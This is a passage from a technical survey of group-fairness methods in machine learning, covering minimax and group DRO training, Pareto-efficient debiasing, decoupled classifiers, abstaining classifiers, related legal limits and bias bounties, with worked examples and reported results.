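A developer who uses a commercial model usually can't change its weights or see its internal vectors. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, show how to build a classifier with smaller gaps between groups from the model's answers, without this access. For each text, they prompt the model for the probability of each combination of label and group, for example that a person earns more than $50,000 and is Black. They correct these probabilities using labelled examples, then use an existing fairness algorithm to train a small classifier on the corrected probabilities.

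The method rests on earlier theorems about parity criteria, such as equal true positive rates. Suppose a classifier must have the same true positive rate for women and men and otherwise be as accurate as possible. The effect of a decision about one text on accuracy depends only on the probability of each label, and its effect on women's true positive rate depends only on the probability that the text describes a woman who truly belongs to the class. The classifier therefore needs no information about the text beyond these probabilities.

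This result identifies the most accurate classifier among those with equal rates. It does not compare each group with the baseline, so the rates may become equal by helping one group at another's expense or by levelling down.

The theorems also require the probabilities to be exactly right, which Xian and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. On the *Bias in Bios* biographies, the probabilities they obtained identified gender with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each gender) of 99.6 percent. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the balanced accuracy for race was only 65.6 percent. Some probabilities may also be unavailable. GPT-4o returned them for only the 20 most likely tokens, so when the researchers asked it to choose among 28 professions, at least eight received an arbitrary low value.

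In tests on five datasets, the method produced good trade-offs between accuracy and parity, especially with little training data. On one income dataset, it reduced each person's record to four numbers, compared with 4,096 in the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, the four numbers gave better results than either the internal vectors or the original data. With more examples, their results stopped improving, and both alternatives did better.

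The study summarises each trade-off as the area under a curve of overall accuracy against the size of the gap. The curve includes only Pareto-optimal classifiers, but here, too, the term refers to accuracy and parity rather than to groups of people. A classifier on this curve can still be less accurate for both groups than the model it replaced.

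## Training for the worst-off group

The methods so far aim at something other than group performance, such as hiding gender or making predictions insensitive to it. Minimax training puts group performance into the objective itself. It looks for the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible:

min over models h, max over groups a: L(a, h)

where L(a, h) is the average loss of model h on group a. If training succeeds, the group that did worst under the baseline does no worse than before. Other groups have no such protection, and usually at least one of them loses.

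Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) has the same objective. It minimises the highest loss over all possible mixtures of the groups, and no mixture has a higher loss than the worst-off group alone.

### How the group weights change

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, set up training as a game between a learner and a regulator:

1. Each group starts with a weight equal to its share of the data.
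2. The learner finds the model with the lowest weighted sum of group losses.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss), which shifts weight towards groups with high losses. The number η sets the speed.
4. The two players repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds. The final model picks one of the T models at random.

In this invented example, two groups of users both write "that's sick". The message is praise in 20 percent of cases in group A and 80 percent in group B, and A writes 80 percent of the messages. The model can't tell who wrote a message, so it must give everyone the same probability p that it is praise. With squared error, the average loss is (p − 0.2)² + 0.16 for A and (p − 0.8)² + 0.16 for B. The best p is the weighted average of 0.2 and 0.8. With η = 5 and the weights rescaled to add up to 1, the game runs as follows:

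| Round | Weight of A | Weight of B | p | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.320 | 0.174 | 0.390 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.424 | 0.454 | 0.225 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 0.508 | 0.492 | 0.495 | 0.247 | 0.253 |
| 4 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Ordinary training would stop after the first round. Minimax training closes the gap between groups A and B by lowering B's loss by 36 percent and raising A's by 43 percent. It therefore reaches base satisfaction but not advanced satisfaction.

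Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) prove in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* that, for each text, a fully flexible model with unlimited data always averages the groups' own label probabilities. A group counts for more if it has a higher weight or is more likely to write that text. The interests of two groups therefore conflict only on texts that both write and that call for different predictions for each group.

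### What the method guarantees

For K groups and losses between 0 and 1, Diana and colleagues prove that after T = ln K / (2ε²) rounds, the highest group loss is within ε of the lowest value any model in the class can reach. For two groups and ε = 0.01, this takes about 3,500 rounds, each with a full training run. The proof assumes that every run finds the best model for the group weights it is given, which is realistic for linear regression but not for neural networks.

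An exact minimax solution cannot harm the group with the highest baseline loss, provided the baseline belongs to the class of models the solution was chosen from. The solution has the lowest worst-group loss in that class, so no group's loss can exceed the baseline's highest. Martinez and colleagues note that, with two groups, the minimax model also has the smallest gap among the models in which neither group can gain without the other losing. Unlike the erasure theorems, the minimax result gives a guarantee about group performance itself.

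Training for the worst-off group protects only that group. Diana and colleagues predicted violent crime rates in US communities, grouped by largest racial group. For mostly white communities, the average squared error rose from 0.005 under ordinary training to a little under 0.02 under training for the worst-off group. With three or more groups, error can also rise for a group in the middle. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth point out in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022) that protecting more groups makes the trade-off with overall error more severe.

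The group with the highest loss is not always the one that debiasing is meant to help. In Martinez and colleagues' test on 1994 census records, ordinary logistic regression predicted income correctly for 92.3 percent of women and 80.5 percent of men. Minimax training therefore favoured men, raising their accuracy to 81.0 percent and lowering women's to 91.9 percent, although both changes are about as large as the variation between test splits.

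For new data, Diana and colleagues prove that a group's loss differs from its loss on the fitting data by an amount of the order of

√[(ln(1/δ) + d ln n) / n]

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of examples from that group, and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of models is. The smallest group has the weakest guarantee. For a modern language model, d is so large that the bound permits almost any loss, and a test on held-out data is more informative.

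### No group does better under equal errors

Suppose that some model in the class gives every group the same loss, e. The minimax model minimizes the highest group loss, so every group's loss under it is at most e. No group therefore has a higher loss under the minimax model than under any equal-error model in the same class.

Diana and colleagues found that forcing equal errors across the seasons in predictions of bicycle rentals in Seoul raised the error for autumn and winter without lowering it for spring or summer. In their test on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, the minimax model's error rates ranged from about 29.5 to 32.5 percent across groups defined by race and sex. The equal-error model's rates were all higher, between 38 and 39 percent.

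This is still weaker than non-harm, because the baseline is rarely an equal-error model. In the "that's sick" example, the minimax solution is as good for both groups as any equal-error model, but group A was better off under the baseline.

### Avoiding unnecessary harm

A model is Pareto-efficient if no other model in its class lowers one group's loss without raising another's. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2019), in *Fairness With Minimal Harm*, look for the Pareto-efficient model with the smallest gap, and describe it as doing no unnecessary harm. Their training loss is the sum, over all groups, of

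L(a) + μₐ · max(L(a) − c, 0)²

where c is a number below every group's loss. The algorithm repeatedly raises μ for the worst-off group and retrains. It keeps the new model if the gap has shrunk and no earlier model was better all round.

They tested the method on a neural network that used clinical notes from intensive care to predict whether a patient died. They divided the patients into eight groups by age (under or over 55), race and outcome. The last column below averages the results for survivors and for patients who died, weighted by their shares of the data. All figures are accuracies in percent.

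| Patients | Survivors | Deaths | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, non-white | 99.1 → 83.4 | 23.4 → 78.6 | 94 → 83 |
| Younger, white | 98.8 → 83.2 | 32.6 → 83.3 | 95 → 83 |
| Older, non-white | 97.5 → 71.4 | 21.4 → 73.3 | 88 → 72 |
| Older, white | 97.9 → 74.6 | 23.4 → 72.5 | 88 → 74 |

The ordinary network missed most deaths, while the new one caught about three-quarters of them. A hospital might well accept more false alarms for that improvement, but accuracy fell by 15 to 27 points for all four groups of survivors. When the groups are defined by age and race alone, overall accuracy fell for every group, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups grew from about 6 points to 12. "No unnecessary harm" allows any loss to one group that makes possible a gain for another, however small.

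### Why reweighting must cost somebody

Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, point out that the ordinary trained model is already Pareto-efficient. Ordinary training minimises

p₁L(1) + p₂L(2) + … + p_K L(K)

where pₐ is group a's share of the data. If another model in the class lowered one group's loss and raised nobody's, this sum would be lower, so the ordinary model would not have been the minimum.

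If the baseline is an ordinary model that exactly minimises its training loss, any other model in the same class that changes a group's loss must raise the loss of at least one group on the fitting data. Advanced satisfaction is then impossible for minimax training, Martinez and colleagues' method and any other choice of group weights. Minimising total loss while capping each group's loss at its baseline value would only return the baseline.

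The argument does not apply to new data, to a measure other than the training loss, to a training run that stopped before the minimum, or to a larger class of models, such as one that allows a separate model for each group. For example, Martinez and colleagues report that minimax logistic regression lowered men's log loss on the held-out census records from 0.411 to 0.395 and left women's at 0.204.

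Tanji and colleagues' own method, BADR, chooses among Pareto-efficient models using any fairness measure the user specifies. Its lower level trains a model with given group weights, and its upper level adjusts the weights to improve the fairness measure. The researchers prove that BADR approaches a point where small changes to the weights no longer help, though other weights might be better. The proof requires strongly convex losses, which regularised logistic regression has but neural networks do not.

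Tanji and colleagues added a common kind of fairness penalty to the training loss on three samples of US employment data. The resulting models were not Pareto-efficient, meaning that other models could do better for one gender without doing worse for the other. BADR avoids this problem, but it puts no limit on how far a group can fall below the baseline.

Minimax training can also leave one group's loss higher than necessary without benefiting any other group. Ensuring that every minimax solution is Pareto-efficient takes a stronger condition than convex group losses, although Tanji and colleagues state that convexity is enough. Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, u and v, and the losses are 1 + u² for group A and v² for group B, both of which are convex. Every model with u = 0 and v between −1 and 1 has the lowest possible maximum loss, but group B's loss is lowest only at v = 0.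 *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) deals with such cases by minimising the highest group loss first, then the second highest, and so on.

### Group DRO in neural networks

Retraining a large neural network in every round would be too expensive. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore update the weights and the model together. For each training example, their algorithm:

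1. multiplies the weight of the example's group by exp(η × the loss on that example);
2. rescales the weights so that they add up to 1;
3. adjusts the model to lower the loss on that example, by a step proportional to the group's weight.

They prove that this converges for convex losses only.

With standard settings, the method often made little difference. A large network can fit nearly every training example, so all groups have a training loss close to zero and there is no worst-off group to favour, but the groups still differ on new data. Sagawa and colleagues had to keep the network from fitting the training data so closely, for example by stopping training early.

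Their text experiment used BERT and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, and models learn to rely on them. Each of the six groups combines one of the three correct answers with the presence or absence of such words. The last three rows show each method's results, in percent, with the best settings the researchers found.

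| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 82.5 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary, tuned | 82.8 | 66.4 |
| Fixed equal weights, tuned | 81.2 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO, tuned | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Tuned group DRO raised the worst-off group's accuracy by at least 11 points. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 points, so at least one other group must have lost at least that much. Giving all groups the same fixed weight lowered both worst-group and average accuracy, which suggests that adapting the weights during training matters. These groups are types of sentence pairs, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to groups of people.

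### RobustDebias

*Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) applies robust optimisation to stereotypes in BERT and three related models. The models learn to fill in masked words in about 157,000 template sentences on gender, race and religion. Each topic is one group, so sentences about women and sentences about men belong to the same group. A model can therefore lower its loss on the worst topic without treating women and men more equally.

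The researchers' own method, RobustDebias, uses a small network to sort the sentences into hidden groups, giving more weight to rare topics, and then concentrates training on the highest losses in each group. These are the results on StereoSet, where the ideal stereotype score is 50:

| Model | Stereotype score, ordinary | Group DRO | RobustDebias | Language score, ordinary → RobustDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
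| BERT | 59.15 | 59.75 | 52.25 | 83.78 → 85.35 |
| RoBERTa | 65.13 | 58.61 | 54.91 | 89.12 → 89.95 |
| DistilBERT | 59.15 | 58.76 | 53.78 | 85.63 → 87.61 |
| ALBERT | 62.35 | 60.59 | 55.92 | 87.63 → 87.69 |

RobustDebias reduced stereotyping in all four models without lowering the language score. But when the training data included three more topics, ALBERT's language score fell from 90.63 under ordinary training to 88.48 under RobustDebias. Gandhi and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

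The comparison with group DRO is less reliable. The paper's formula for group DRO weights each group's average loss by the group's share of the batch, which gives the ordinary average loss. Group DRO and ordinary training had clearly different results for RoBERTa, so the experiments probably used a different formula. The study also does not test whether any group of people gets better or worse results.

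### A bounded loss for each vector

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, prove a limit on the damage from debiasing. Their method is for models such as CLIP, which encode images and texts as vectors of length 1 and match them by cosine similarity. For the text "a photo of a doctor", it works as follows:

1. A language model writes versions of the text that mention a man or a woman. The difference between their average vectors gives a gender direction.
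2. The method splits the original vector into a part along that direction, of length q, and a remainder of length p.
3. It shortens the gender part to a length α and stretches the remainder so that the whole vector again has length 1.

Setting α = 0 gives a full projection, and setting α = q leaves the vector unchanged. The utility loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors. A formula sets α so that the remaining gender information and the utility loss are the same fraction of their maximums. With q = 0.6 and p = 0.8, α is 0.24 and the utility loss is 0.08, which are each 40 percent of their maximums: 0.6 with no change and 0.2 with a full projection.

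The theorem bounds the utility loss for each vector and shows that the similarity between an image and a text changes by at most √(2Vᵢ) + √(2Vₜ), where Vᵢ and Vₜ are their utility losses. If both losses are 0.08, the similarity can change by 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is enough to change which label the model picks. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not directly guarantee performance on any task. It also gives no guarantee for any group of people. They use "Pareto-optimal" to describe the solution's trade-off between gender information and similarity to the original vector.

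In the tests, the damage was usually small. When CLIP classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 54.0 to 56.5. The largest gap in true positive rate between groups defined by gender and age, averaged over the hair colours, fell from 25.1 to 23.6 points. In a search task, the right image was among the first five results for 81.1 percent of queries, down from 83.8 percent. These are overall scores and gaps, so they don't show which groups gained or lost.

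### NH-Fair: thirteen methods and a per-group rule

NH-Fair, Tan and colleagues' benchmark, checks each group's result against a well-tuned ordinary model. It covers 13 methods and seven image datasets. Six datasets show people, grouped by gender, race, age or skin type, and the seventh shows birds, grouped by background. The researchers tuned every method separately on each dataset, which took more than 10,000 hours of GPU time. One method could not handle one of the datasets, which leaves 90 comparisons on test data:

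| Result compared with the baseline | All methods | RandAugment | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups better | 29 | 7 | 1 |
| Only the worse-off group better | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the better-off group better | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Both groups worse | 39 | 0 | 5 |

Apart from RandAugment, the methods improved both groups in 22 of 83 comparisons, about the quarter expected if each group's score were independently as likely to rise as fall. Group DRO is meant to raise the worst-off group's average score, but it lowered that score on five of the seven datasets. One likely reason is that the baseline was strong.

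Tan and colleagues conclude that RandAugment consistently improves parity without sacrificing accuracy, but their figures support the claim about accuracy better than the one about parity. The performance gap narrowed on only two of the seven datasets, from 4.31 to 3.78 points and from 2.92 to 2.51. RandAugment therefore met the non-harm condition on all seven datasets but reached advanced satisfaction on only two. It improved equalised odds, which compares error rates within each true label, on four datasets.

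Larger vision-language models showed a similar pattern. Tan and colleagues asked models from four families questions about five of the image datasets. Averaged over the datasets, the largest model in every family had a higher worst-group accuracy than the smallest, but the average gap was wider in two of the four families. In Llama 3.2, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.3 percent in the smaller version to 70.5 percent in the larger, while the gap grew from 10.1 to 11.1 points.

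None of these tasks uses text alone, so the counts may not carry over to language models. The need for a well-tuned baseline still applies, and so does the proof that ordinary training is already Pareto-efficient, because the proof doesn't depend on the kind of data.

RandAugment's success is the result least likely to transfer to text. A slightly rotated photograph still shows the same person, but a random change to a sentence can change its meaning. Counterfactual augmentation, for example, lowered average accuracy in Wang and colleagues' tests on Civil Comments. Translating a text into another language and back, as Korkmaz and colleagues did, is probably closer to RandAugment, but they did not compare results across groups.

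## Separate models for separate groups

A single model often has to compromise between groups. When two groups of users meant opposite things by "that's sick", minimax training could help group B only by making the model worse for group A. A developer who knows which group each message came from can avoid this by training one model for each group. The average squared error then falls from 0.174 to 0.160 for A and from 0.390 to 0.160 for B.

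Researchers call separate models for separate groups decoupled classifiers. They had almost no effect in Zhu and colleagues' test on biographies, but unlike most debiasing methods, they come with a proof about harm to each group. The proof doesn't cover the performance gap between groups, which can grow if the better-off group gains more.

### Rationality and envy-freeness

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, start from two principles of medical ethics: do the best you can for each patient, and do no harm. They compare each group's own model with a pooled model, which is trained on everyone and ignores group membership. Let R(a, h) be the error rate of model h for group a in the whole population, hₐ the group's own model and h₀ the pooled one. The paper sets two conditions:

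- Rationality: R(a, hₐ) ≤ R(a, h₀) for every group a.
- Envy-freeness: R(a, hₐ) ≤ R(a, h_b) for all groups a and b.

Rationality is the non-harm condition with the pooled model as the baseline. Envy-freeness adds that no group would do better with another group's model. Both conditions concern group averages, so a new model that corrects the predictions for five people in a group and makes them wrong for four others still passes.

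The paper gives a small example in which each person has two yes-or-no features. The table shows how many people have a positive label and how many have a negative one.

| Features | Group A, positive / negative | Group B, positive / negative |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50 / 101 | 100 / 50 |
| (0, 1) | 101 / 50 | 50 / 100 |
| (1, 0) | 101 / 50 | 50 / 100 |
| (1, 1) | 101 / 50 | 50 / 100 |

The features mean opposite things in the two groups. When the groups are pooled, every row has a 151 to 150 majority in the direction that suits A, so the pooled model is the best possible for A and the worst possible for B.

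| Model | Error, A | Error, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 33.1% | 66.7% | 33.6 points |
| Pooled, with equal accuracy required | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Separate | 33.1% | 33.3% | 0.2 points |

Requiring equal accuracy closes the gap at A's expense. Separate models nearly close it without harming anyone, which meets advanced satisfaction.

Giving one model the group label as an extra input may not be enough to match separate models. In a second example from the paper, a feature indicates a positive label in one group and a negative label in the other. A separate linear classifier for each group makes no errors, but a single one must make some, even with the group label, because it gives the feature the same weight for everyone.

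### Deciding when to split

On the fitting data, both conditions follow from how the models are trained. Group a's model makes the fewest errors on group a of any model in its class. The pooled model and the other groups' models belong to the same class, so none of them can make fewer errors on group a.

This argument holds only if training directly minimises the number of errors. Most training minimises a smoother loss instead, and the model with the lowest loss may not make the fewest errors. Ustun and colleagues therefore fit linear classifiers by integer programming, an exact search method that often took minutes on their data and could not be used to train a large language model.

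When people differ in several attributes, training a model for every combination can leave too little data for each. The paper's procedure looks for a safer division:

1. Start with one model for everyone.
2. Try splitting each current group by an attribute, such as age or gender, and train a model for each part.
3. Keep the split with the lowest estimated risk of violating rationality or envy-freeness. Larger groups and larger gains on the training data lower this estimate.
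4. Repeat until no further split is possible, saving the set of models from every round.
5. Test each saved set on held-out data, and discard it if any group does significantly worse with its own model than with the pooled model or another group's model.
6. Choose from the remaining sets, for example by taking the one with the lowest error for the worst-off group.

The tests cover the smallest groups, such as older women, even when all women share one model. But step 5 keeps a set of models unless the data show harm, a rule the paper calls "optimistic." If a group's new model makes three errors that the pooled model avoided and corrects none, the paper's test gives a p-value of 0.125, so the model passes at the 10 percent level. In a test group of 20 people, those three errors lower accuracy by 15 percentage points. The paper's correction for testing many groups makes such harm even harder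 to detect.

### Why small groups have less protection

A theorem in the same paper gives conditions under which the guarantee extends to new people from the same population. Let m be the smallest margin by which a group's own model beats the alternatives on the training data. Both conditions hold for all groups with probability at least 1 − δ if, for every group, m is above zero and the number of people in the group is at least

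[64 ln |H| + 4 ln(2K²/δ)] / m²

where |H| is the number of models in the class and K the number of groups. With 1,000 possible models, two groups, 95 percent confidence and a margin of ten points, each group needs about 46,000 people. Halving the margin quadruples that number. Few minority groups in real datasets are large enough, so in practice the developer must rely on tests.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *To Split or Not to Split*. They prove that the best separate models never harm a group when data are unlimited, but that with limited data the smaller group's model may overfit by learning chance patterns in its sample.

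Clinical data show how often this happens. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) trained separate logistic regressions for groups defined by age and sex, or by age and HIV status, and compared them with a model that ignored these attributes. The table shows how much separate models reduced test error, in percentage points, so a negative number means harm.

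| Dataset | Patients | Groups | Overall | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart | 181 | 4 | 2.6 | 10.6 | −8.4 |
| apnea | 1,152 | 6 | 7.0 | 21.7 | −7.8 |
| cardio_eicu | 1,341 | 4 | −0.9 | 13.0 | −8.6 |
| cardio_mimic | 5,289 | 4 | 2.2 | 7.9 | −0.0 |
| saps | 7,797 | 4 | 0.4 | 3.5 | −23.3 |
| mortality | 25,366 | 6 | 3.2 | 20.8 | −0.6 |

Separate models lowered the overall error on five of the six datasets, but on four datasets at least one group lost more than seven points. Two of the three largest datasets had almost no losses. The third, saps, divides patients by HIV status, and the groups with HIV were presumably small. The results on the heart dataset are weak evidence because its test set had only about nine patients per group.

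### No harm, but sometimes a wider gap

Rationality does not limit the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups (the gap), which sometimes grew in the experiments by Ustun and colleagues. The table shows the results of their full procedure on five datasets. Tests on held-out data found no violation of rationality or envy-freeness in any of them.

| Prediction | Groups | Models | Largest gain for a group | Change in gap |
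|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 9 | 10.0 | +1.9 |
| Sleep apnea | 6 | 2 | 30.8 | −6.8 |
| Rearrest | 6 | 2 | 2.2 | −2.6 |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 4 | 2.8 | +0.8 |
| Rearrest for violence | 6 | 6 | 14.4 | −8.4 |

The gap grew on two of the five datasets. On the apnea data, the researchers also trained a separate logistic regression for each of the six groups. They again found no violation, but the gap grew by 12.5 points. A developer who checked only for harm would have accepted either set of apnea models, although only one narrowed the gap.

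A newer method lets the developer choose between the two aims. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a separate image representation and classifier for each group, then use validation data to decide whether each group should get its own model or the pooled one. The developer can always use the pooled model for everyone, so at least one choice harms no group on the validation data, though it may leave the gap unchanged.

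These are two of the three test runs on detecting glaucoma, an eye disease, with patients grouped by gender. The scores are AUROC in percent.

| Run and choice | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2, pooled model | 79.98 | 82.90 | 2.92 |
| Run 2, best validation score for each group | 79.98 | 83.83 | 3.85 |
| Run 3, pooled model | 80.45 | 82.02 | 1.57 |
| Run 3, best validation score for each group | 82.17 | 83.13 | 0.96 |
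| Run 3, smallest gap without harm | 82.17 | 82.02 | 0.15 |

In run 2, picking the best model for each group harmed no group but widened the gap between them. In run 3, the last row meets advanced satisfaction only because group 2 keeps the pooled model when a better one is available. Group 2 loses nothing compared with the baseline, but it loses 1.11 points compared with the better model, which the developer has already trained. Whether this counts as levelling down depends on whether the baseline or the better model is the right comparison.

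Simpler separate classifiers, which shared one image representation, gave mixed results. With glaucoma patients grouped by race, the worst-served group's score rose from 78.13 to 80.44, but the gap between groups widened from 6.58 to 7.17 points. On less balanced skin disease data, with patients grouped by age, the worst-served group's score fell from 75.13 to 73.73 and the gap also widened.

### Groups learned without demographic labels

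Developers often don't know users' race or gender. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, train one network to sort people into groups by their other features, together with a separate classifier for each group. The training objective favors classifiers that do better on their own group than both a single classifier trained on everyone and the other groups' classifiers.

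The guarantee covers the groups that the method has learned, which may not match any demographic group. Suppose a learned group contains 80 men and 20 women, and its new classifier corrects ten errors about men but makes five new ones about women. Accuracy for the whole group rises by five points, while accuracy for the women falls by 25.

The paper's first theorem is also weaker than a guarantee for each learned group. It states that the average advantage over all K groups, as measured on the data, is within ε of its true value with probability at least

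1 − 2K(K + 1) exp(−2ε²n / 9)

where n is the size of the smallest group. For two groups and an error of at most ten points, 95 percent confidence requires about 2,500 people in the smaller group. Because this is an average, one group's gain can hide another's loss. The proof also treats the classifiers as fixed before anyone sees the data, although the method trains them on those data.

A second theorem compares the learned groups with groups based on a real demographic attribute. It limits how far the learned groups' average advantage can fall below that of the demographic groups, but the limit is tight only if the two groupings are similar. This theorem does not guarantee that no demographic group is harmed either.

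In tests on five datasets, the method had higher overall accuracy than the pooled model, for example 74.24 percent against 70.72 percent on German credit data. Between 2 and 13 percent of people received a wrong prediction that the pooled model or another group's model would have got right. On the three datasets where Cai and colleagues counted violations, they found none among the learned groups, and the gap between those groups shrank. But they reported these counts for the run with the best test accuracy, which favours their method.

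A method that learns the groups from the features always gives two people with identical features the same prediction. It therefore cannot help with "that's sick", where the message is the same and only the writer's group differs.

### Models that decline to answer

Some researchers instead let a model abstain, leaving difficult cases to a person. *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm* (Yin, Ton and colleagues, 2024) starts from an existing classifier. In the first of two stages, integer programming decides for each training example whether to keep the classifier's prediction, reverse it or abstain. The solution must keep the gap below a chosen limit ε and each group's abstention rate below a cap. Each group's error rate among the answered cases must also be no higher than before.

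This gives an exact guarantee on the training data. But the first stage uses the true labels, which nobody has for new cases, so the second stage trains neural networks to imitate the first stage's decisions. The networks matched 76 to 98 percent of these decisions on the training data, depending on the dataset and settings. The paper reports that group accuracy sometimes fell slightly below the original classifier's.

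One of its theorems gives the exact price of non-harm when both groups must receive "yes" predictions at nearly the same rate. Let b₁ and b₂ be the groups' base rates, with b₁ the higher, and e₁ and e₂ their original error rates. A solution exists only if the cap on abstentions for group 1 is at least

1 − (1 + ε + e₂ − b₁ + b₂) / (1 − e₁)

With base rates 30 points apart, error rates of 10 percent and a permitted gap of 5 points, this is 1 − 0.85/0.9, or about 5.6 percent. It falls to zero when the permitted gap is 10 points, which is also the threshold in Zhao and Gordon's bound. For a gap of 5 points, their bound requires the two error rates to sum to at least 25 percent if the model answers everyone, but the original rates sum to only 20 percent. The model can therefore avoid harm only by leaving some cases unanswered.

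For equal true positive rates, the paper proves that a solution always exists, even without abstentions. This is less useful than it sounds, because a procedure that knows the true labels can reverse every wrong prediction. The paper acknowledges this and proposes an extra constraint to exclude such solutions.

The no-harm condition also doesn't account for people who get no answer. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 of 100 people. A new version abstains on 20 people, 18 of whom the old model had classified correctly, and is wrong about 8 of the remaining 80. Its error rate is still 10 percent, so the condition holds, but 18 people have lost a correct answer. Whether they are worse off depends on how quickly and how well somebody else handles their cases. A chatbot that declined more questions in one dialect would serve speakers of that dialect worse, even if the answers it did give them were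 just as accurate.

Abstentions can also fall unevenly. Yin and colleagues show that requiring similar abstention rates across groups can only raise the lowest achievable error. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues warn in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) that abstaining may reduce errors only for majority groups, which widens the gap between groups. In the benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024), models that abstained when uncertain made fewer errors, but models that never abstained scored best on five of six fairness measures. Schreuder and Chzhen's method in *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) limits both the gap and the abstention rate, and these limits hold for finite samples and any starting classifier. The method's guarantee about errors still depends on how good that classifier is.

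### Knowing a user's group

Using separate models requires knowing each new user's group, which text often doesn't reveal reliably. In the example with two features, suppose a program guesses the group and is wrong 20 percent of the time. Group A's error rate is then 0.8 × 33.1 + 0.2 × 66.9, or about 40 percent, compared with 33 percent under the pooled model. Group B still gains, but the guarantee for A no longer holds.

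Asking users for their group is more accurate if they answer truthfully. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that when rationality and envy-freeness hold, members of each group can expect the best predictions if they report their group correctly. When these conditions fail, some groups do better by lying or saying nothing. In a model that predicted deaths among patients with kidney injury, men whose recorded race was "other" would have had an error rate 5.6 points lower if they had reported a different race. Even with a good model, people may reasonably refuse to disclose something sensitive when the gain is small.

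Collecting more attributes makes it harder to check that every group benefits. Paes, Long and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* that with 19 or more yes-or-no attributes, nobody could reliably verify this, even with data on eight billion people.

A large language model may not always need a group label. Wang, Hsu and colleagues prove that separate models help most when the groups' inputs look alike but require different predictions. If the inputs look different, a single model that is flexible enough can learn to treat them differently. For example, a model that recognises a dialect from a long message can adapt to it, so a group label would help most with short or ambiguous texts.

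The law may also forbid separate models. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Separate hiring models for women and men would probably violate it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race or sex, but Wang, Hsu and colleagues note that it lets lenders consider age under certain conditions. They add that using such attributes to improve accuracy can be legal in healthcare.

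The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The prohibition does not cover gender or age. The EU's AI Act allows some processing of these protected data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, but this does not by itself permit a company to treat groups differently.

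The EU's Racial Equality Directive defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. That test compares people in different groups, whereas rationality compares each group's new model with its old one. A company could therefore satisfy rationality for every ethnic group and still face a discrimination claim from people in a group with a less accurate model.

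## Accepting only changes that pass a test for every group

A developer can keep the baseline in use and replace it for a group only after held-out data show that the replacement serves that group better. Bias bounties build a model through many such replacements. Seldonian algorithms apply a similar test to a whole model before its release. The proofs for both methods cover new people from the same population, but they require a lot of test data for small groups and are hard to apply to models that write free text.

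### Bias bounties

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its software. Globus-Harris and colleagues designed a similar scheme for prediction models. Anyone may submit a pair (g, h), where g is a rule that sorts inputs into members and non-members of a group, and h is a model that supposedly does better on that group than the current model f. Submitters must include h to show that f's errors are avoidable. Otherwise they could claim rewards for pointing out that f does badly on blurry photographs, which perhaps no model can read.

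The organiser then uses held-out data to measure the group's share μ of the examples and the fall Δ in the group's average loss when h replaces f. If the product μΔ is large enough, the new model uses h for members of the group and f for everyone else.

The overall loss falls by exactly μΔ, because predictions outside the group don't change. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and every accepted pair lowers the overall loss by at least ε, the organiser can accept at most 1/ε pairs before no such improvement remains. Christopher Tosh and Daniel Hsu independently published the same rule in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021).

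Tanji and colleagues' argument that reweighting must make some group worse off does not apply here, because it concerns a fixed class of models and each accepted pair enlarges the class.

### Repairs when groups overlap

The accepted pairs form a decision list. For each new input, the program checks the most recently accepted group first, then the one before it, and so on, and uses the baseline if the input belongs to none of them. This can undo earlier improvements, because when a person belongs to two groups, the one accepted later takes precedence.

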